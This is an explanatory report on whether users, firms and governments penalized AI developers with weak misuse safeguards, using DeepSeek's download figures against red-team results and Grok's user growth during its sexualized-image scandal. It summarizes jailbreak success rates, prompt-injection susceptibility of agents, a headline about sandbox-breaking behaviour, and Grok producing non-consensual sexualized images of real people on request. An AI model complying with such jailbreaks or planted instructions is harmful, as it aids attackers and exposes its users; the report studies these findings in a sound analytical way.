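# Whether users, enterprises and governments penalized AI developers with weak misuse safeguards

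## What misuse safeguards are and why buyers might ignore them

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to individuals, businesses and governments. A model that can find bugs in one firm's software can also help someone break into another's, and the knowledge that makes it useful to a biologist could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Developers differ a good deal in how much they do to prevent such misuse. Judging from the evidence whether their customers cared between January 2025 and December 2026 requires some definitions and a little economics.

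Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to help cause mass harm, mainly with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or large cyberattacks. This definition excludes other complaints about AI companies, such as careless handling of personal data, control by a foreign government, offensive output, and contract terms that forbid the customer certain uses. Developers can lose business over these complaints too, so counting them as misuse concerns would greatly exaggerate how often weak safeguards were penalized.

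### Four kinds of safeguard

A misuse safeguard is any measure that makes catastrophic misuse harder. The most basic is training a model to refuse harmful requests. During training, human raters or other AI models give the model lower scores when it answers harmful questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Magic said it would train its models to refuse requests for help in causing harm, such as a request to write a cybersecurity exploit. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, describes this training as the first line of defence, but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse.

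Filters are separate from the model. A classifier, a program that sorts text into harmless and suspect, checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and intervenes when something looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set up filters that pass questions on some topics, including cybersecurity, to a weaker model.

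Monitoring means tracking accounts over time. A developer might notice that a customer's fifty innocent-looking questions add up to a plan for an attack, and pass the account to a human reviewer. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, monitoring does not reduce risk by itself. It detects and escalates problems, which helps only if somebody reviews the case, cuts off access or withdraws the system.

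The last kind is restricted access, where the developer decides who may use the dangerous abilities. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

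Developers increasingly layer these measures so that an attacker who gets past one meets another. Only a developer that runs the model on its own servers can use all of them. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer's filters, monitoring and access rules don't apply to those copies. The trained refusals are part of the downloaded model, but a skilled user can remove them with further training.

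Five developers appear repeatedly in the evidence. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes its models as open weights and also offers a free chatbot app. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which brought AI chatbots to the general public in late 2022. Google builds the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine and office software. Anthropic makes the Claude models and earns most of its money from businesses.

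### What enters a buyer's sum

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, so neither buyer nor seller has to account for it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of a vehicle fault, which can hurt the occupants but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. Market forces give the manufacturer much less reason to protect pedestrians than occupants, so economists expect it to spend too little on pedestrian safety. Nearly all the victims of catastrophic AI misuse would be bystanders too. If someone used a chatbot to help spread a pathogen, the developer's other customers would suffer only as members of the public.

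A simple model shows what this does to sales. Say that a buyer compares suppliers by

net benefit = V − P − F − L

and takes the highest. V is what the model is worth to the buyer in a year and P is its price. F is friction: harmless requests that the model refuses, slower answers, the nuisance of monitoring. L is the loss that the buyer itself expects from the supplier's faults, such as a data leak or a lawsuit. Now let H be the expected harm to everyone else from attackers who use that supplier's model. H appears nowhere in the sum.

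Buyers experience safeguards largely as friction. Classifiers that read text can add significant delay and computing expense, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that the model's filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic described as equally strong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Companies seldom work that hard to reduce friction their customers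 don't notice. However, the same figures suggest that friction is shrinking, and a developer that gets it close to zero gives buyers little reason to go elsewhere. Friction from monitoring may be harder to reduce, because monitoring can require the developer to keep text that the customer considers confidential. Some business customers resisted it in 2026.

A hypothetical mid-sized company must choose between supplier A, which has strong safeguards, and supplier B, which has weak ones. Their models do the job equally well, but A's price is higher by exactly the amount it spends on running its safeguards.

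| Per year (illustrative) | A: strong safeguards | B: weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer, V | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Price, P | $400,000 | $380,000 |
| Friction, F | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| Buyer's own expected loss, L | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Net benefit | $575,000 | $597,000 |

The company picks B and comes out $22,000 ahead, even though B's weakness doubles the company's expected loss. Suppose B has 2,000 customers like this one, and its weak safeguards add a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that costs outsiders $100 billion. The expected harm to outsiders is $100 million a year, more than twice the $44 million that the customers gain in total by choosing B. If each customer had to pay its $50,000 share of that harm, all 2,000 would move to A.

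A conscientious buyer might decide to count H anyway, but leaving B changes very little. The attacker needs only one account or downloaded copy, and has it whether or not a particular company renews its contract. One customer's departure therefore doesn't cut the expected harm by $50,000. The harm stays roughly the same until so many customers have left that B improves its safeguards or closes. Even then, the attacker may be able to use another model. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by an expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

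A company might still have reason to leave B, because nobody knows how many departures would force B to reform, so any one departure has a small chance of being decisive. If that chance is 1 in 4,000, leaving averts $25,000 of expected harm at a cost of $22,000. But to act on this, the company would have to value strangers' losses as highly as its own and stake money on a probability it cannot estimate. Some individuals reason this way about eating meat or flying, but a purchasing department probably won't.

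In this example, safeguards would decide the sale if B's disadvantage in L grew by more than $22,000, because B would then lose the contract. An extra one-in-ten chance of a $250,000 loss would be enough, since it adds an expected loss of $25,000. Most arguments that buyers will punish weak safeguards rest on the claim that L is larger than it looks.

### Why buyers cannot see what they are getting

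Even a buyer that wanted strong safeguards would have trouble recognising them. Shoppers can judge clothes by inspecting them before they buy, and wine by drinking it, to use two examples from Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods*. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after the purchase and has to take on trust. Car repair is the usual example. A driver whose car runs again knows that the fault is gone, but not whether the mechanic replaced a part that only needed adjusting. This is the reason for the old advice to ask for the replaced part, which opens *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006).

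Customers learn little about a model's misuse safeguards by using it. An ordinary business never asks for help with a nerve agent, so it doesn't find out how the model would respond. A year without a known attack is also weak evidence, because such attacks are rare with any supplier. Refusals of harmless requests can even mislead customers, since they show that a filter exists but not that it would stop a determined attacker. A crude filter may refuse more requests than a better one while providing less protection.

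Markets for credence goods can still work. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers have reason to be honest if a few conditions hold. One is that the customer can verify what the seller provided or is protected by a liability rule against an inadequate job. Verification is weak for AI. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring, and evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks in 2025, but outsiders find it difficult to check whether the companies follow them, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* notes. In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the consultancy Forrester describes the safeguards as a control that customers depend on but do not operate.

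Outsiders can fill part of the gap by publishing red-team tests, in which people or programs try to get a model to produce harmful output. Buyers can learn things from the results that they can't learn from ordinary use. The results need careful reading, though, because even strong safeguards fail. The 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. Careful developers therefore differ from careless ones in how much work an attack takes, which a headline failure rate may not capture.

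Clear labels may not be enough to change what buyers choose. In the worked example, the company takes B even though it knows everything about both suppliers. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) describes an experimental market in which people choose AI systems to help with decisions without knowing which are any good. In that market, even a simple badge can reduce harmful purchases if it reliably identifies the inaccurate systems. But those buyers want accuracy for themselves, and they find out after use whether they got it. A label on misuse safeguards would tell buyers about a danger to other people.

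### Why buyers might care after all

Liability could put H into the price. If a court could make B pay for the attack, B would face an expected cost of $100 million a year and would have to raise its price by $50,000 per customer or improve its safeguards. Buyers would then leave suppliers with weak safeguards even if they never considered misuse. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and judged that the largest technology companies could meet it but that many AI start-ups might not. The illustrative attack would cost five times as much. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also limits the analysis to accidents. In a case of deliberate misuse, a court would have to divide the blame between the developer and the criminal.

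Most companies worry more immediately about reputation by association, since they would rather not be named in the news as customers of a chatbot that helped a terrorist. Studies of other industries support this worry less than one might expect. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), by Armour, Mayer and Polo, examined firms penalised by British regulators, who suited the study because they announced the offence and the penalty together at the end of the case. The researchers measured the abnormal movement in a firm's share price over the three days around the announcement, subtracted the fine and any compensation, and treated the rest as lost reputation. That loss was nearly nine times the size of the fine, but all of it came from offences against customers or investors, such as mis-selling and accounting fraud. When the victims were outsiders, as in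 tax evasion or environmental crime, the announcement had no effect on the share price, according to the researchers' VoxEU column on the study, which covers penalties from 2001 to 2011.

American research on polluters supports the same conclusion. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced that result and also found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data. Share prices reflect investors' expectations and are only an indirect measure of customers' behavior, but investors who expected a boycott would have sold their shares.

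A mass-casualty attack is far more serious than tax evasion or ordinary pollution, though, and the response to one might be much stronger. Trout cites nuclear power as a precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and embarrassing facts began to come out, other nuclear operators pressed for a settlement because each new disclosure hurt them too. Such a penalty is heavy but poorly targeted, because a careless developer benefits from its rivals' good reputation before a disaster and they share the damage to its reputation afterwards.

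Buyers may also treat misuse safeguards as a sign of something they do care about. A purchasing manager cannot inspect how a developer stores data or tests its updates, and might assume that a company careless about bioweapons is careless about these too. This is plausible, since in the economic research that Trout reviews, a firm's reputation can often substitute for missing information about a product's safety, though less effectively as competition increases. A developer could then lose sales over a bad red-team report even if no buyer was concerned about terrorism. The buyers would probably record their reason as security or reliability.

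The overlap between resisting misuse and protecting the customer matters more, because it raises L directly. An AI agent that reads email or web pages may encounter text planted by an attacker to redirect it, which is called prompt injection. A model that resists manipulative instructions is harder for a criminal to exploit and to turn against its owner. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how similar losses to customers can give a developer a reason to invest in safety. In the model, one developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. A firm's cost per unit is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training data, so accidents become rarer as n grows, with diminishing returns. The firms bear the cost of accidents, but the developer gains by preventing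 them because a safer model is worth more to the firms and it can bargain for part of that value in its fee. Because the developer gets only part of the value, Tsoy finds that it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole.

Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risk. Trout similarly argues that competition rewards developers for fixing frequent faults that cost customers money, such as invented facts, but that work on rare and uncertain catastrophes brings no dependable advantage. Buyers therefore have reason to reward some safeguards but not others. A bank, for example, benefits from an agent that resists manipulation but not from a filter on virology questions.

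The buyer's calculation describes governments less well than banks. The outsiders are a government's own citizens, so H belongs in its calculation, and it can act on a whole market, while a company can only stop buying for itself. In 2026, the discovery of a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 (a way of getting round the model's safeguards) prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reported on 1 July, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, that the models had returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This looks like a case of a government penalizing a developer, but the US government was acting as a regulator, not a customer, and the developer already had extensive filters.

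### Five tests of a buyer penalty

A buyer penalty is a loss of users, sales, contracts or access that a developer suffers because its safeguards are weak. The cause is hard to establish because developers with weak safeguards, like any others, also lose customers over price, quality, politics and fashion. The following questions help to separate those losses from a buyer penalty. They work equally well for checking a developer's claim that its safeguards gained it customers.

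1. Did the loss follow disclosure? Buyers cannot punish a weakness they have not heard of, so the fall should come after a red-team report or an incident made it public. Timing alone proves little, because a new app loses downloads after the first rush in any case. That matters for DeepSeek, whose app surged in January 2025. And if no loss followed, buyers may have known and not cared, or never have known.

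2. Did buyers give misuse as the reason? A stated reason is the ground that a buyer or official gives in writing for avoiding or banning a product. It is imperfect evidence, since officials may choose whichever ground is easiest to defend, and a company that writes "security" may mean several things. Still, if a ban order cites data storage at length and never mentions weapons or cyberattacks, it takes a good deal of extra evidence to count it as a penalty for weak misuse safeguards.

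3. Did comparable developers escape it? The useful comparison is a developer with a similar product and price, at the same time, and stronger safeguards. If both lost customers, the cause was probably something they shared, such as a general turn against AI or a better model from a third company.

4. Did it last? In the worked example weak safeguards save supplier B $20,000 per customer every year. A bad week in the download charts will not outweigh that, and neither will a suspension that ends before the next invoice. A penalty gives a developer reason to change only if it costs more than the safeguards would have.

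5. Would it have happened with perfect safeguards? Imagine that the developer's model had refused every dangerous request that anyone ever put to it, and change nothing else. A ministry that bars a Chinese chatbot because users' data go to servers in China would bar it all the same.

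## DeepSeek's downloads before and after the red-team reports

Tens of millions of people installed DeepSeek's app in the same fortnight that security companies published evidence that its safeguards were weak. This makes it one of the better cases for checking whether such disclosures drive users away. The dates only partly support the account people often give, that users read the warnings and installed the app anyway.

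### From release to first place

DeepSeek released its app on 11 January 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese DeepSeek surpasses 110 million cumulative downloads within one month of launch*. Other accounts put the launch as early as the 10th or as late as the 25th, probably because hardly anyone noticed it at first. QuestMobile, a Chinese data firm, estimated 285,000 downloads for the week of 13 to 19 January. On 20 January DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding, for a fraction of the reported training cost. QuestMobile estimated 2.26 million downloads for that week.

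The app climbed the download charts quickly at the end of that week. Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* estimates that about 99,000 of its first million downloads were on American iPhones. On Sunday 26 January it was second in the US App Store, behind ChatGPT. Later Appfigures data, reported in Gulf News' *DeepSeek app holds top global spot in downloads, led by India*, show it reaching first place that same day, but QuestMobile dates this to the 27th. It was certainly first by 8:21 UTC on Monday the 27th, the time on Bloomberg's *China's DeepSeek Tops iPhone Downloads and Spurs AI Selloff* (2025). In India the app rose from 102nd to first in two days, according to Sensor Tower figures in Business Standard's *Disruptive China's AI DeepSeek most downloaded app on Apple iOS in India*.

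Technology shares fell sharply on Monday 27 January because investors feared that cheap Chinese models would undercut American ones, and the news coverage publicized DeepSeek's free app. QuestMobile estimated that the app had 63 million downloads from 27 January to 2 February, about 28 times as many as the week before. Its estimate of total downloads passed 110 million on 9 February, which implies at least 44 million from 3 to 9 February.

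Other firms' totals are far lower. AppMagic put the app at just over 2 million downloads on 28 January, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek AI underscores consumers' willingness to embrace Chinese tech* (2025). Sensor Tower estimated 16 million in the app's first 18 days, against 9 million for ChatGPT's app in its first 18 days. Some of the difference must come from coverage, since Appfigures, for example, leaves out the third-party app stores that operate in China. Some must come from timing, because downloads were growing so fast that a two-day lag changes the total severalfold. Totals from different firms therefore can't be combined, but one firm's weekly series is still a fair guide to whether downloads were rising or falling.

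### What the testers found

The first red-team report on R1, *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025) by the cyber-intelligence company KELA, came out on 27 January, the day of the market fall. It describes how KELA's testers got the model to produce malware and instructions for making explosives and toxins. Some of their techniques had been public for two years, and OpenAI had since blocked them in its own models. The report gives examples but no success rate, so it shows that R1 could be misused but not how much more easily than its rivals.

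Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 kinds of harmful request, and ran an automated attack against several models. All 50 attacks on R1 succeeded, and the exercise cost less than $50. *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) dates the result to Friday 31 January.

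Attacks succeeded 100% of the time against R1, compared with 26% against OpenAI's o1-preview and 36% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. Futurism reported 96% for Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, a difference from R1 of two answers out of 50. The rate was 86% for GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. On this test, R1 was much weaker than the American models with the strongest safeguards but only somewhat weaker than the one most people were already using. HarmBench also includes misinformation and general harm, so the result doesn't measure help with weapons or large cyberattacks.

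The red-team results were easy to misread. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that GPT-4o blocked 86% of harmful prompts and Gemini 64%, but these were the shares of attacks that got through. A model that blocked 86% would have failed only 14% of the time, and the lowest failure rate SecurityWeek gives is 26%, for o1. The rest of the comparison group ranged from 36% to 96%. If specialists can misread the results, ordinary customers had little chance of using them to rank suppliers.

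Enkrypt AI, which sells security tools for AI systems, ran tests closer to catastrophic misuse. In its *Red Teaming Report* (2025), 13% of attacks seeking dangerous information on chemistry, biology or cybersecurity succeeded against R1. The company put this at 3.5 times the rate for o1 and Claude 3 Opus and twice the rate for GPT-4o, which implies about 4% for the first two and 6 or 7% for GPT-4o. R1 also produced harmful content, such as criminal planning and advice on illegal weapons, in 45% of tests, 11 times as often as o1. For malware and other insecure code, R1's rate was 78%, 1.25 times GPT-4o's, which implies about 62% for GPT-4o. Enkrypt AI put the 11-fold ratio in the headline of its announcement on 31 January.

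It isn't clear how dangerous the successful answers were. The one chemical example that Enkrypt AI printed explains how a warfare agent damages DNA, which is ordinary toxicology. Anthropic's test was meant to avoid this problem by asking for bioweapons information that a person can't easily find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the test in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025), an interview published on 5 February. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other that Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information, but that current models were not yet literally dangerous in this way. His claim about DeepSeek came from a competitor, and outsiders couldn't check it because he gave no prompt count, model version or success rate.

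The later government evaluation was better documented. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published it on 30 September 2025. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they worked on, which, unlike answering malicious requests, directly harms the customer.

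| Tester and date | Requests | Compared with | Result for DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| KELA, 27 January 2025 | Selected examples on malware, explosives and toxins; no count | Versions of ChatGPT | R1 complied; no rate given |
| Cisco, 31 January 2025 | 50 from HarmBench | o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 | 100% of attacks succeeded; others 26% to 96% |
| Enkrypt AI, 31 January 2025 | Chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, among other categories; no count | o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus | 13% succeeded; 2 to 3.5 times the others |
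| Anthropic, 5 February 2025 | Hard-to-find bioweapons information; no count | Other models that Anthropic had tested | No blocks; among the worst tested |
| CAISI, 30 September 2025 | Overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | 94% answered; reference models 8% |

All of these testers had a stake in the results. KELA, Cisco and Enkrypt AI sell protection against the faults they reported, Anthropic sells a rival model, and the US commerce secretary used CAISI's release to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Still, they used different methods and all found DeepSeek's safeguards weak. By February 2025, anyone who followed technology news could have known that R1's safeguards were poor.

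### "Despite" and the dates

NIST's summary says that DeepSeek had become a leading developer despite the risks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* has a subheading to the same effect. To test this claim, the table below sets the reports beside QuestMobile's figures. The fourth row is calculated by subtraction from the running total. The last two rows come from QuestMobile's quarterly averages, 81.11 million downloads a month in the first quarter and 22.58 million in the second, as given in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate*. Both rows assume that QuestMobile counted in the same way throughout.

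| Period in 2025 | Downloads per week (QuestMobile) | Reports published |
|---|---|---|
| 13–19 January | 285,000 | None of the five |
| 20–26 January | 2.26 million | None of the five |
| 27 January–2 February | 63 million | KELA on the first day; Cisco and Enkrypt AI on the fifth |
| 3–9 February | At least 44 million | Anthropic's test on the third day |
| 10 February–31 March | About 19 million | |
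| April–June | About 5 million | |

The app had reached first place, or was within hours of it, before any of the red-team reports appeared. It is therefore wrong to say that the app rose to first place despite the reports, because people who downloaded it up to 26 January could not have read them.

KELA's report has the opposite problem. Downloads rose enormously in the week that began with its publication, but the report was a specialist firm's blog post competing with front-page news of a market crash. When Fortune covered KELA's findings two days later (Meyer, 2025, *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation*), the app was already the most popular download in the United States. Very few of the 63 million can have heard of KELA, so nobody could have expected its report to stop the rush.

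A buyer penalty might be visible only in the week after Cisco's and Enkrypt AI's reports, when downloads fell by up to 30%, from 63 million to about 44 million. Even if the reports caused the entire fall, DeepSeek would have lost about 19 million downloads in a week when it still gained nearly 20 times as many as in the last week before the tests. The reports surely didn't cause all of it, because the first rush for a new app always fades and the decline went on for months at a fairly steady pace. Downloads did not drop suddenly after 31 January, as they would after a scandal, though weekly figures are too coarse to rule out a small sudden drop.

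Even a small drop in downloads could not be attributed to concern about misuse, because reports of DeepSeek's security and privacy problems came out around the same time. On 29 January the cloud-security company Wiz revealed that DeepSeek had left a database of chat histories publicly accessible. On 6 February NowSecure reported that the iPhone app sent some data without encryption, and by then governments including Italy's had begun to ban DeepSeek. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) covered all of this on 6 February and noted that the app was still third among free apps in Apple's store and first on Google Play. KELA's own report raised privacy as well as misuse, advising companies to be careful partly because Chinese law can require DeepSeek to share data. Readers who avoided the app because of that report might have been worried about trade secrets rather than misuse, and download charts can't distinguish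 between the two.

Later downloads can fairly be described as coming "despite" the red-team reports, since those users could have known about the findings, even if most didn't. DeepSeek had at least 44 million downloads in the week after Cisco's result and about 130 million more by the end of March.

### What a download records

Trackers can only estimate installations, since the app stores and the developer hold the actual records, and the estimates can be hard to reconcile. For January 2025, Aicpb.com put DeepSeek's average daily users at 22.2 million, about 42% of ChatGPT's, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek hit 33.7 million users in January*. QuestMobile estimated that the app had barely 2.5 million downloads by 26 January. The website may account for some of the gap, since it had existed for longer and was receiving 8.2 million visits a day by 25 January, according to Similarweb data in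 TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long*.

Even a perfect download count wouldn't show why people installed the app. It was free, and installing it didn't mean giving up ChatGPT. A person who tried it for five minutes out of curiosity counts the same as one who moved all their work to it. Some downloads must have come from journalists and security researchers who wanted to see why it was getting so much attention, and a warning can even attract people. Nobody recorded whether users who deleted the app were bored, annoyed by slow answers or worried about terrorism.

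Users can easily leave a free chatbot for a comparable one, so even a mild dislike of weak safeguards should have been enough to make them switch. Few visibly did, which suggests that the dislike was rare or that users never heard about the problem. Download figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but they are evidence against a strong and widespread reaction among people who had heard the news.

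Downloads of the models themselves come from a better-informed group. Developers who download R1's parameters from a model-sharing site tend to read technical news, and many would have seen Cisco's result. Download counts are imperfect, since one team may download the same files many times and automated systems do so constantly. But according to NIST, these downloads rose by nearly 1,000%, or about elevenfold, between January and September 2025, a period of bad test results for the models.

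A few developers disagreed about the red-team result in the comments under Cisco's post. One wrote that unfiltered output looked like a feature, and another that people who build applications may prefer a model with fewer guardrails. A third hoped that everyone would avoid DeepSeek until further notice, and a fourth pointed out that GPT-4o and Llama hadn't done much better. These comments aren't a representative sample, but they show that the result made some potential users like the model more, so looking only for buyer penalties would miss part of the reaction.

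### Why usage fell later

DeepSeek eventually lost users, at least in mainland China, where the data is most complete. New downloads fell by 72% between the first and second quarters of 2025, but monthly active users fell by only 9%, to 170 million, according to Tech Edition (2025). The number of users is the better guide, because new downloads fall once most of the people who want an app have it, even if nobody leaves. That number declined slowly. QuestMobile estimated it at 143 million in August 2025, 145 million in September and 130 million in May 2026.

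DeepSeek's share of users fell much more steeply. Based on figures in Parameter, about half of the 287 million people who used stand-alone AI apps in September 2025 used DeepSeek. By May 2026, its share was about a quarter of 499 million users, based on figures in TechNode (2026). Over the same period, Doubao, the chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, grew from 172 million users to 382 million, and Alibaba's Qwen app reached 167 million.

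Most explanations for DeepSeek's decline concern quality. Its users complained of wrong answers, slow responses and unstable service, The Asia Business Daily reported, and the company missed the May 2025 date planned for its next model, R2. Meanwhile, its rivals kept adding features. ByteDance gave Doubao real-time video calls in May 2025, and almost 40% of the people who left DeepSeek that month went to Doubao, according to Chow in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app*. China's largest technology companies then spent billions to win chatbot users around Lunar New Year 2026. Doubao's daily users quadrupled to more than 100 million within weeks, Pan and Goh reported for Reuters. DeepSeek would probably have lost market share to spending on that scale however strong its safeguards were.

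Removal from app stores explains little of this, because the users QuestMobile counted were in mainland China, where foreign regulators had no power over the stores. The Chinese figures are also a poor test of whether users cared about safety. The red-team reports came from American and other foreign firms, were written in English and compared R1 with models that aren't officially available in China, so many of the users who moved to Doubao may never have seen them.

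Evidence from the rest of the world is thinner but easier to interpret. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 3 July 2025) found that DeepSeek's share of AI app traffic had declined since its peak, and that the number of visits to its website had fallen while visits to its main rivals' sites grew. The Asia Business Daily gives the firm's figures for DeepSeek's share of usage as 7.2% early in the year and about 3% by July. Over the same period, use of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models on other companies' servers grew nearly twentyfold.

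That split suggests customers left DeepSeek's own service for reasons unrelated to how readily R1 answers a question about toxins. The other companies were running the same downloaded parameters, with the same trained refusals, so customers who objected to a model that would help a criminal should have avoided it on any server. Instead, demand shifted to hosts that ran it better. Zhou and colleagues attribute the move to DeepSeek's slow responses and the limited amount of text its service could handle at once, both results of a decision to save computing power for research. Privacy may have contributed too, since an American host keeps the data out of China. The comparison isn't perfect, because people who rent models through a host are mostly developers, and some hosts may add filters of their own.

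Amodei's account of the market fits this. He told Schneider that a model's strength accounts for about 80 to 90% of how much it has mattered as a competitor, so safeguards could account for only a small part. He was talking about Anthropic's own sales as part of an argument about open weights, so the figure doesn't measure what customers think about safety.

DeepSeek's newer models provide a last, weaker test, because their refusals looked strong on the surface. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, but that three kinds of attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that this model, from another Chinese developer, answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but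 much more often than American ones. Customers who cared about misuse would have had little reason to return to DeepSeek for V4 Pro, and those who didn't care had the same reasons as before to choose on speed, price and features.

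## Grok's and Claude's user numbers during public controversies

Many of DeepSeek's users may never have heard about its red-team results. Two controversies over American chatbots in early 2026 got far more attention. In January, Grok was producing sexualized images of real people, and its share of American users rose. At the end of February, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and some ChatGPT users left for Claude. Both controversies are evidence of how users respond to widely publicized bad news about a chatbot, though neither was about catastrophic misuse.

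### Grok gained users during the image scandal

In late December 2025, people on X, Musk's social network, began tagging Grok and telling it to undress people in photographs. Images of nearly naked women and children spread there, and regulators in several countries opened inquiries. In January xAI said it had added measures to block sexualized images of real people, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

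Over the same weeks, Grok's app rose from 44th in Apple's app store on the day after Christmas to 4th in January, and from 62nd to 13th on Google Play, according to Molla's *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings*. Its daily downloads rose from about 500,000 in late December to nearly 1 million in early January, according to *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026).

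The research firm Apptopia is the source of two sets of figures for Grok's market share. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) gives 1.9% for January 2025, 14% for December and 17.8% for January 2026. Apptopia's own monthly brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), gives Grok 12% of daily US app users in December and 15.2% in January.

The difference comes from which apps count as the market. In the Reuters figures for January 2026, ChatGPT has 52.9%, Gemini 29.4% and Grok 17.8%. These add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they leave out Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and every other app. In Apptopia's brief, the same three apps have 45.3%, 25.2% and 15.2%, or 85.7% together, and dividing each by 85.7% reproduces the Reuters figures to within a tenth of a percentage point. Reuters therefore seems to have reported Grok's share among the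 three biggest apps, so 15.2% is the better estimate for the whole market. By either measure, Grok's share grew by about 27% in a month.

Even the lower figure can overstate how common Grok was, because it covers only people who open a chatbot app on a given day. In a survey on 17–23 February, 8% of American adults said they ever used Grok and 44% said they used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

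Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Reuters that cross-promotion with X was probably the biggest reason for Grok's growth. X put Grok on its navigation bar and bundled premium Grok access with some paid subscriptions. This explains Grok's long rise well, but it is less convincing for January. Grok's share rose by about 4 points between September and December, then by another 3 points in January alone, so something besides steady promotion probably helped that month.

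One possible explanation is publicity. News reports about the images also made a large audience aware of the app, much as the market crash had done for DeepSeek a year earlier. Another is demand for the images. Molla reported that when X limited Grok's image tool to paying users, xAI left the separate app and website largely unchanged. Anyone who wanted such pictures without paying had a reason to install the app. In early February, Reuters found that the chatbot still produced them on request, after X's restrictions had stopped Grok's X account from doing so. An xAI executive told staff that month that the company was generating 6 billion images in 30 days, six times the figure Google had given for its own tool, though the 6 billion included images of every kind.

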